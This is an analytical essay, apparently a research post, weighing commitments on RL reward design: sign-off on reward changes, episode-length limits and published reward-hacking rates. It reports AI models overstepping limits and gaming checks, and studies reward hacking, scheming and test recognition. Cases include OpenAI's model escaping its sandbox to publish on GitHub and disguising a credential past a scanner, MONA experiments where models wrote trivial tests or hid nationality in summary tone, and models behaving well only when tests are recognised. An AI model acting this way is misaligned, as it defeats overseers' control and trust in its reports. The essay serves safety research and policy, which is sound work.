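OpenAI's procedure requires approval for whole runs. The candidate commitment would require approval for each change to the reward design, including changes in the middle of a run. Suppose senior leaders approve the hypothetical run of 500 environments, and on its twelfth day an engineer adds a reward for user approval to 40 of them. The safety case now describes a reward the company no longer uses. Under the guidelines, a new problem that could invalidate a safety case should trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. That provision might apply here, but the example given is a security vulnerability, and an engineer who adds a reward signal presumably regards it as an improvement.

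One advantage of gating a whole run is that reviewers see all the signals and weights together, which nobody seems to have done well enough with GPT-4o. A review of the day-twelve edit alone could miss an interaction with something another team changed on day nine. Developers can combine the two kinds of gate by using the run's safety case as a baseline and having reviewers judge each later change by the whole reward that would result.

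Safety reviewers could not sign off on every edit to reward design. If engineers revised each of 500 environments twice a month, there would be 1,000 changes to review. At an hour per change, every person with a veto would need 1,000 hours, but a 30-day month has only 720. Reviewers would either hold up training or approve changes without reading them. A workable rule needs a materiality threshold, which is a test for which changes are important enough to need sign-off.

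### How nuclear and medical regulators sort changes

American nuclear regulators have had to solve a similar problem, because a reactor's operator makes more changes to the plant and its procedures than the regulator can approve. Every reactor has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents that engineers have analysed. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), governs changes to what the report describes.

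A nuclear plant operator first decides whether a modification counts as a change, which it does if it affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how staff perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The operator then checks the change against eight criteria. If it meets any of them, or requires an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence, the operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making it.

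Four of the criteria apply if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of a known accident, or the likelihood or consequences of a safety equipment malfunction. Two apply if the change could cause a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. Another applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last applies if the operator departs from the method it used to show that the plant was safe.

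If a change meets none of the criteria, the operator can proceed without approval but must record why it didn't need any. It sends the NRC a summary at least every two years and keeps the records. It must keep those for changes to the plant itself for as long as it holds the licence.

The phrase "minimal increase" came from a revision of an older rule, which depended on whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". NRC staff proposed dropping that term and letting operators make changes that increased risk only minimally (NRC, 1999). A threshold of zero would also be a poor choice for reward changes, since almost any edit to a grader could conceivably make some hack slightly easier.

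The criterion about methods carries over especially well. A developer that swaps its reward-hacking detector for one with lower recall changes its evidence that the reward is working, without changing the reward itself. The criteria about frequency carry over badly because they depend on a list of known accidents with estimated probabilities, and nobody has such a list for RL. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

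The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes differently. AI software in medical devices may need repeated adjustment, and a manufacturer normally has to make a new marketing submission to modify such a device significantly. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). The plan contains the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

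A company whose software reads chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would name that change, set the accuracy test that each new version must pass, and explain what could go wrong. Once the FDA had authorised the plan along with the device, the company could retrain the software for each new scanner without another submission. Using the software to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025 and, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, is not legally enforceable.

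The nuclear rule sorts each proposed change by its likely effect. The FDA's approach depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change and set a test for it in advance. That suits routine work on RL environments, where engineers can predict most of the repairs they will make, but the nuclear rule is better for changes no one foresaw.

### An illustrative three-tier rule

The following rule illustrates how a developer could combine the two approaches. No developer or regulator has adopted it.

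| Tier | Changes covered | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Edits that leave the training signal the same, such as faster test code | The engineer logs the edit and the reason |
| 2. Planned change | Kinds of change that the run's safety case lists in advance, each with its own test: closing a known loophole, adding an environment of an existing type, moving a weight within a stated range | A second engineer confirms that the change is on the list and has passed its test |
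| 3. Sign-off | A new source of reward; a new type of environment; removing or weakening a check or penalty; letting a grader read the chain of thought; replacing a grader model or the hacking detector; any change above the numerical threshold | Another team member writes a dissent, and named senior reviewers approve, each with a veto |

The numerical threshold could come from a stored sample of past attempts. Engineers would score the sample with the old reward and with the new one, work out each attempt's advantage both ways, and count the attempts that only the new reward would reinforce:

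$$N = \frac{\text{attempts with } A_{\text{old}} \le 0 \text{ and } A_{\text{new}} > 0}{\text{all attempts in the sample}}.$$

Changes with $N$ above, say, 2% would go to the third tier. $N$ measures what the model would learn, which can't be judged from the size of an edit. Doubling every score is a large edit, for example, but $N$ is zero because the mean and standard deviation also double, which leaves every advantage the same. In the invented sycophancy example, adding either new signal alone gives $N = 0$ for the pair of answers, but adding both gives $N = 50\%$ because the flattering answer's advantage goes from −1 to +1.

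That example also shows why $A_{\text{old}}$ should come from the reward that senior reviewers last approved in full, not from the version just before the latest edit. Otherwise a long series of edits, each just under the threshold, could add up to a very different reward. The nuclear rule is less strict on this point because it treats the safety report as including the changes an operator has already made.

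Under this rule, the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update would have gone straight to the third tier, whatever its $N$, because it was a new source of reward. Fixing the `run_tests()` loophole would be a planned change, and it would not normally raise $N$ much, because catching a hack mostly removes reinforcement from attempts that used it.

A stored sample contains only what earlier models did. If an edit opens a loophole that no model has yet found, $N$ will be zero and the change will look harmless. The fixed list in the third tier covers some of these cases, such as the removal of a check. For the rest, engineers could have a recent checkpoint try to hack the new grader before the run uses it, and add any hacks it finds to the sample.

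## The case for limiting episode length and outcome-based rewards

A limit on the training method would apply even if nobody had noticed a problem, whereas publishing a reward-hacking rate and requiring sign-off both depend on someone recognising one. The limit would also rule out some harmless training, so it needs a stronger argument than the other two commitments do.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) argues that long episodes and rewards for results alone make a model more likely to scheme. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that they make a model more likely to learn hacks that nobody can detect. Neither work proposes a limit as a company commitment, and the common elements that METR found in published safety frameworks do not include one.

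### What counts as an episode

Carlsmith asks whether a model might do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its own situation, and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks. Such a plan requires the model to understand that it is in training, care about something that happens after the episode ends, and conclude that scoring well now will help bring that about. Limits on episode length target the second requirement, because a model that cares about nothing beyond the episode has no later goal to protect.

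Carlsmith bases his argument on the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time after an action over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring the consequences. He distinguishes this from the "intuitive episode", which is an episode in the usual sense. If a company trains a model from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything after 1 July. It can be much shorter. If a model collects gold coins and every update depends only on the coins it gets within ten minutes, the incentivized episode is ten minutes.

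The intuitive and incentivized episodes do not always match. Carlsmith discusses an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which a simple agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training took no account of later days, the agent should learn to take the point. Agents trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO, did so. But two of the five agents trained with Q-learning, another method, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore rewards on later days. A developer could therefore cap its episodes at one day and still train the model to optimize for the next day's reward.

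### How a goal could outlast the episode

Carlsmith describes two main routes to a goal that extends beyond the episode. In the first, the model picks up the goal by accident. The coin collector might learn to want gold coins with no time limit, because a model with this goal scores just as well in training as one that wants coins in the next ten minutes. Goals may well have no time limit by default, since someone who wants a maths problem solved usually still wants it solved after the exam. Once the model understands that it is in training, it may work out that scoring well and avoiding modification will bring it more coins in the long run.

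In the second route, training gives the model a longer-term goal because a schemer scores better. A model whose short-term goal earns mediocre scores would do better if it sought high scores in order to serve a long-term goal, so the updates might push it that way. Carlsmith is less sure that this would work, because each update is tiny and has to improve the score by itself, and a slightly longer-term goal may not make a model any more likely to scheme.

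Training also works against both routes. It never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises the model whenever that concern lowers its score. Developers can add to this pressure by offering the coin collector a choice between coins now and more coins later, then training it not to wait. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards, a schemer might recognise the test and take the coins now.

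Carlsmith points out that these pressures apply as much to a month-long episode as to a five-minute one. He still thinks longer episodes make lasting goals somewhat more likely, because they would train a model to think about distant consequences and understand them well, both of which scheming requires. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about a whole month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future, but he calls it very hazy and says it isn't clear how to justify it.

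A firmer reason to cap episode length does not depend on the model having lasting goals. A model that wants only a high score in the current episode could still fake good behaviour, or try to take control of its own scoring, if this would raise its score before the episode ended. Few such plans could succeed within five minutes, but many more could within a month. Carlsmith notes that such a model looks more like a schemer as episodes get longer, though he does not count it as one.

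He says much less about outcome-based reward, but his definition of an episode clearly bears on it. If the score depends only on the final result, how training treats the model's first action depends on everything that followed. If reviewers instead score each action without seeing its results, and later scores don't affect how training treats earlier actions, the incentivized episode is a single action.

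The main reply to these arguments is that episode length limits what training can penalise, but not what the model ends up wanting. Carlsmith himself compares training with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years. Evolution therefore cannot have selected anyone for caring about the next trillion years, yet some people do.

Developers also often want a model's concerns to outlast the episode. A chatbot's training episodes may last a few minutes, but its developer wants it to refuse to help with a bomb that will go off in ten years. A company that wants a model to raise next year's profits can't wait a year to score each action, so it might reward actions according to the profits it predicts. Carlsmith thinks this also raises the risk of scheming, because the predictions can direct the model's attention as far ahead as the company likes. Predictions are also noisier than results,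 which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal the model is learning. A cap on episode length would not prevent any of this. Carlsmith does mention shorter tasks as one fairly simple way developers may be able to reduce the risk, but he has no experiment showing how much they would help.

### Four things a limit could cap

A promise to limit long or outcome-based training could mean at least four things. The example wordings here are invented.

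| What the limit caps | Example | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or tokens per episode | No episode has more than 200 tool calls | A reward based on a result that arrives weeks later |
| The span over which training credits later reward to earlier actions | No action gets credit for a reward more than 20 steps later | Episodes of any length |
| The share of reward that depends on outcomes alone | Scores for individual steps make up at least half of the total | Credit for the final result at every step |
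| The domains where outcome-based reward is allowed | Outcome-based reward only for mathematics and for code with hidden tests | Long episodes within those domains |

A cap on steps is the easiest limit to state, but steps are a poor measure of time. If a model sent ten emails in ten steps and the developer scored them by sales over the next month, what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode would last a month.

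Many RL methods already limit the span of credit through a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps after an action counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value when training judges that action. If the model got a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total would be

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and this total is a common measure of the effective horizon. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value. With 0.999, it counts for 61%.

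A commitment would therefore have to give the discount factor to at least three decimal places and define a step. If a step is a token, 100 steps make a short paragraph, but if it is a tool call, 100 steps could be an afternoon's work. GRPO, as described earlier, has no discount, so credit extends over the whole episode.

Discounting also never reduces a reward's weight to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 200 that arrives 500 steps later is worth about 1.3 now, more than an immediate reward of 1. A hard cut-off gives no weight to rewards past a fixed number of steps, so even a very large reward beyond it has no direct effect.

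### How MONA changes the objective

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) sets the cut-off at a single step. It is the most developed technical alternative to ordinary RL on long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It builds on research into process-based reward by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023).

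MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model must combine at least two steps to get a high score. For example, a model might block a sensor in one step and exploit the blind spot in another. A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so writing a whole program can be one step.

In situation $s_i$, ordinary RL favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

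$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected from all later steps. MONA drops the sum and puts an approval score in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a team of researchers, but its approval must not depend on what the action led to. A step that sets up a later hack then earns nothing extra unless the step itself looks useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer doesn't suspect a hack.

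Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary RL gives a model an incentive to control all its later situations and rewards, and that MONA limits this incentive to the current ones. The current rewards include the approval score, so the model still has a reason to make an action look better than it is. They also prove that with ideal approval, MONA would earn as much reward as the best possible strategy. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA earns at least as much as the expert. But there is no proof that MONA always prevents multi-step hacks, because a model trained this way can still set one up by accident if the first step earns an immediate reward.

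### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments that each allowed a multi-step hack. Both methods scored each step the same way and differed only in whether later scores could affect the training of earlier steps.

The first environment is a coding task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The model writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how well they cover the problem. This score has a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

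Suppose ten narrow tests and ten varied ones both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's program then passes all the narrow tests but only 70% of the varied ones. Ignoring small penalties, ordinary RL gives the test-writing step a total of 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 for the narrow tests and 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for the varied ones, which creates an incentive to write narrow tests. MONA gives 0.09 in both cases, so it creates no incentive to write one kind over the other.

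In the experiment, ordinary RL led to this kind of hack. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the model wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests that used an already sorted list. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward than the other model but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten random seeds and got the same pattern.

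This test was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement in training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

The second environment involves loan applications. The model first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the synthetic data, income and expenses predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

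The model trained with ordinary RL scored above that limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent. When her application listed her as Welsh, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, and when it listed her as English, the summary emphasized how little disposable income she had. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to the 0.4 limit, and the swap barely affected its performance.

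In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL still kept nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before training. The monitor's score therefore had little effect in this test, and MONA's benefit came almost entirely from cutting off credit for the later decision.

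The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode is supposed to end when the camera detects the first box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. An honest solution that took 10 steps would earn 0.90 points, while a hack that took 25 would earn 1.75.

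With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. With random noise in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizon. If blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon was safe. A developer choosing a horizon for a real model would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

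MONA could also remove the hack from an agent that already used it every time. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth environment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions. The result was inconclusive because ordinary RL did not produce the stable collusion they had expected.

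These experiments demonstrate the mechanism well, but only on a small scale. The tests with language models had two steps, and the longer test, on a toy grid, had at most 50. These results don't show how MONA would perform on an agent that takes thousands of steps.

The most useful finding for a commitment is that the model trained with ordinary RL hacked even though it also received scores for individual steps. A promise to raise the share of process-based reward might therefore achieve little if later rewards still affected earlier actions. In the invented scores for the coding task, narrow and varied tests earn the same at the first step, so giving that step more weight would not remove the advantage of narrow tests. The results support a cap on how far back a reward can reinforce earlier actions, but they don't directly support a cap on episode length, because MONA left the episodes as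 long as before.

Even that cap would miss many of the hacks developers already see. The model can exploit the `run_tests()` loophole in a single submission, and the GPT-4o update rewarded flattery within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent single-step hacks, including sycophancy, and that developers should combine it with other methods.

### Approval that depends on results

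MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval. The hack returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the options for approval by how much each depends on results. In one of the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. At the other extreme, overseers play out the whole task, observe the reward and base their approval on that, which amounts to ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues leave finding the best point in between to later work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) takes up this question by reproducing the grid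 environment and studying approval given by a trained model. It warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on results. A company that promised to train on approval would have to state what its overseers see before they score an action.

Carlsmith's argument raises a different concern about approval. An overseer who rewards actions for their expected long-term usefulness is teaching the model to pursue distant results, even though the episodes are short, and he thinks this makes scheming more likely. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from Ngo (2020), that a model trained in a short-sighted way may still learn to plan ahead for its own purposes. None of their tests measured scheming. The evidence that MONA prevents multi-step hacks is much stronger than the evidence that it keeps a model's goals short-term.

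They do not recommend it for current systems, partly because it may reduce performance, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. Their one exception is close to a usable rule. If a monitor's judgement is part of the reward, as in the loan test, developers should not let later rewards affect every earlier step unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. A company could adopt this limit in particular domains without changing the rest of its training.

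### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the best-known failures of a model built for long tasks. The model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use inside the company, it sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

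OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

These failures resemble multi-step hacks. OpenAI observes that each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. thezvi blames the training, arguing that OpenAI trained the model not to give up, and that the model also persisted when it reached the limits of its sandbox.

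That explanation is plausible, but the incidents do not show that long training episodes were the cause. OpenAI did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on short episodes. The company stresses persistence, which a developer could also reward in short episodes. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, according to OpenAI, and did not require shorter episodes.

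Long use could also explain part of the increase. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is about 1% over 10 steps and about 63% over 1,000 steps, even though the model is the same. The model also did not behave like a schemer in the credential case, since it told the user that it was getting around the scanner.

To isolate the effect of episode length, a developer could train two copies of one checkpoint on similar tasks, one with long episodes and one with short ones, until they were about equally capable. It could then give both the same long tasks and compare how often each broke its instructions. The developer could also train a third copy on long episodes but credit each action only for rewards that came soon after it. Comparing this copy with the other two would show whether episode length or the span of credit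 mattered more.

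## The case against fixing training methods in advance

Until someone runs an experiment like this, a developer that capped episode length would be giving up part of its method based only on a theory. Some people would object to the promise even if the theory were right, because they think AI companies should not fix their methods in advance. In their view, a company should keep assessing how dangerous its models are, publish its reasoning, and stay free to change its methods.

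Anthropic has done the most to turn this view into a policy. David Robinson, who explained in October 2026 why he had resigned from OpenAI, adds an argument about company culture. Neither was writing about reward-hacking rates, sign-off on reward changes or episode limits, so some extrapolation is needed to apply their reasoning to them.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, drops that commitment.

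Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites competition as the main reason not to fix commitments in advance, since a company that paused alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. GovAI explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had also come to see lists of specific controls for future models as "overly rigid", and it now prefers to set out what a developer should have to argue.

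The pledge was weaker than it looked because, according to GovAI, a footnote in the policy from its second version on let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do.

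In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, and internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training processes that conflict with Anthropic's constitution, the public document that shapes how its models behave.

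thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls all this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it also decides whether its own argument for safety is good enough. He thinks a company that badly wants to go ahead can always produce an argument that convinces itself. GovAI is more favourable overall, but it too objects that Anthropic will be grading its own homework. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model above the very high capability bar just described.

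This criticism is especially strong for training, because Anthropic lists training methods among the details it may redact. A public Risk Report could leave out the reward design. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review. That helps, but the trust doesn't have to request one.

### Methods change faster than policies

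Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not yet exist. When the company wrote the first version in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. A training rule written then would probably have concerned how people rated single replies, and would have had little bearing on a coding agent that can overwrite its own tests.

Anthropic's early technical rules aged quickly. By October 2024, it had replaced several of them:

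| 2023 approach | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough from a dangerous threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Spending 1% of training compute on drawing out a model's abilities | Matching the effort expected of an adversary | New research can make specific methods outdated |
| A sixfold safety buffer between tested and dangerous models | Informal estimates of how capabilities will grow | The science could not support a precise figure |
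| Detailed lists of safeguards | Overall standards for security and deployment | Safeguards can adapt as understanding improves |

These rules covered testing and safeguards, and reward design probably changes faster than either. An outdated rule can also force a company to keep a poor safeguard. Suppose a developer had promised in 2024 that scores for individual steps would make up at least half of every reward. The MONA experiments in 2025 suggested that scoring individual steps does little to prevent multi-step hacks if later rewards still reinforce earlier actions. The developer would have had to keep relying on a weak safeguard or break a public promise.

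A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, would address much of this problem. A developer could adopt an episode cap for twelve months, then publish its evidence for keeping, changing or dropping the cap. Frequent revision is practical. Anthropic (2026) lists three updates to version 3.0 within about three months, and the company had reached version 3.4 by July.

A developer could let a cap lapse just when it started to matter. To prevent this, it could promise to keep the rules in force at the start of a training run until the run ends. It could not then drop the cap halfway through because the model had stopped improving.

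Even with a sunset clause, limits on episode length or outcome-based reward are the commitments most likely to go out of date, because they name a particular method. Sign-off is the least likely to, since reviewers can examine any kind of reward, including kinds not yet invented. A developer that promises to publish its reward-hacking rate would have to update the definition and the detector when methods change, but it could still keep the promise.

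### Judging the finished model

A developer could comply with a cap on episode length by training on short episodes, then give its model wide access to internal systems and barely monitor it. Another developer with a similar model might train on long episodes but restrict access and check the model's work closely. The second model may well pose less risk, but its developer would violate the cap.

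Anthropic's policy shows how a developer could argue about overall risk. When a model has the opportunity to sabotage the company that built it, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the model will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The evidence could include restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and signs that it doesn't tend to deceive people. A developer could make this argument whatever training method it used.

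But much of that evidence comes from tests, which become less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee it will always be able to make the argument about sabotage, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it doesn't suspect a test, recognises a share $r$ of its tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Then

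$$\text{measured rate} = (1-r)\,m.$$

If two models each misbehave in 5% of the cases where they don't suspect a test ($m$ = 5%), and never when they do, then one that recognises half its tests will misbehave in 2.5% of them, and one that recognises 90% will misbehave in 0.5%. The second model will look five times safer even though $m$ is the same for both. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew the share of tests each model recognises ($r$), but $r$ is hard to measure when a model hides its suspicions.

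Judging what a model can do is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Some information about training does not depend on the model's behaviour. A reviewer can find the `run_tests()` loophole in the environment's code whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. Reward-hacking rates are less independent of it, since a model might also behave well in training because it expects someone to read the transcripts.

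Risk Reports also come late, because they cover models already in use inside or outside the company. A report that revealed a badly designed reward would appear after the model had learned from it. thezvi makes the related complaint that nothing in version 3.0 has to happen before Anthropic releases a model.

The case for judging the finished model is a valid objection to all three candidate commitments if a developer offers them in place of a risk assessment, because none of them would show what a model can do or who has access to it. But they could supply evidence for the assessment. A Risk Report that included the reward-hacking rate and the record of approvals would be more convincing than one that relied on tests alone.

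### Effort goes where outsiders can see it

Staff have limited time, and they can tell from a public rule which part of their work outsiders will notice. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In one round its teams finished three days late, and Anthropic says they used the delay to improve the tests. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model attempt a task several times and keeping the best result. Anthropic concluded that the schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, and it extended the interval to six months.

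A published reward-hacking rate could easily have the same effect. In the hypothetical run where all 30,000 flags came from 15 broken environments, repairing those 15 would reduce the flagged rate to zero. Managers would then have little reason to pay for work on the other 485 environments, or on flattery and other faults that the detector can't pick up.

This objection applies mainly to publishing a rate, because a rate is a single number that people will compare. Sign-off has a broader scope, although reviewing routine edits takes reviewers' time away from other work. A cap on episode length takes little further effort once engineers have set it.

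But public targets are also useful because they put pressure on staff. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function", counts it among the successes of its earlier policies, and designed the Roadmap to have the same effect. The Roadmap can misdirect effort too. One of the two goals that Anthropic reported achieving in April 2026 was to launch ambitious research projects, and a company can launch a project without learning anything from it. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

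Similarly, a developer could add new kinds of reward hacking to its definition as familiar hacks became rare, while still reporting the rate under the old definition so that people could compare runs.

### Rules in a weak safety culture

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He therefore knows OpenAI's written rules unusually well, but in his essay for The Atlantic, quoted by thezvi, he writes that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

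David Robinson's main complaint is that OpenAI releases systems, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that one of his examples is a kill switch that failed to stop a rogue agent. A company could comply with a rule requiring a kill switch and still have that failure.

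Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. He also thinks making sure more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching will take new science, which no rule about present methods can supply.

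thezvi applies the point to commitments more directly. He has come to think that they are hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people who are determined to game a rule will find a way. This tells against all three candidates, but most of all against sign-off, which depends on the reviewers' judgement. If a company treats the written dissent as paperwork, its reviewers can approve every change and the approval log will still look perfect. A published rate depends on staff choosing an honest detector. An episode cap requires less goodwill, since software can enforce it.

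Robinson's essay is one former employee's account, and it deals more with launches than with reward design. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. But Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI alongside Robinson, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

The industries that Robinson admires do have many rules, and some of them probably help maintain the culture. Under the American rule on reactor changes, an operator that makes a change without approval must record why the change didn't need it. Staff who have to write that explanation every time are likely to get used to asking whether a change is safe.

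Rules also help conscientious employees report problems. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and updates its board on the reports every quarter. An engineer who saw a colleague add an unapproved reward signal could report a clear breach if the company required sign-off, but only a difference of opinion if the company just had a goal of designing rewards carefully.

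Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change at OpenAI, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. A veto would at least let someone in his position delay a change while others considered it. He also thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies, and outsiders can apply pressure more easily when a company has promised something specific.

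## Does the reward-hacking rate track the danger?

Outside pressure helps only if it pushes a company towards safer models. Of the three candidate commitments, publishing a reward-hacking rate would give outsiders the most specific target for that pressure. The case for publishing it assumes that a model that learns to cheat its graders may become dangerous in other ways. Researchers have tested this assumption several times since late 2025, with conflicting results.

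### Anthropic's experiment in its own coding environments

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops from narrow training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that RL could produce it. They trained a model on coding tasks in production environments, the kind Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to hack these environments and then misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding rewards.

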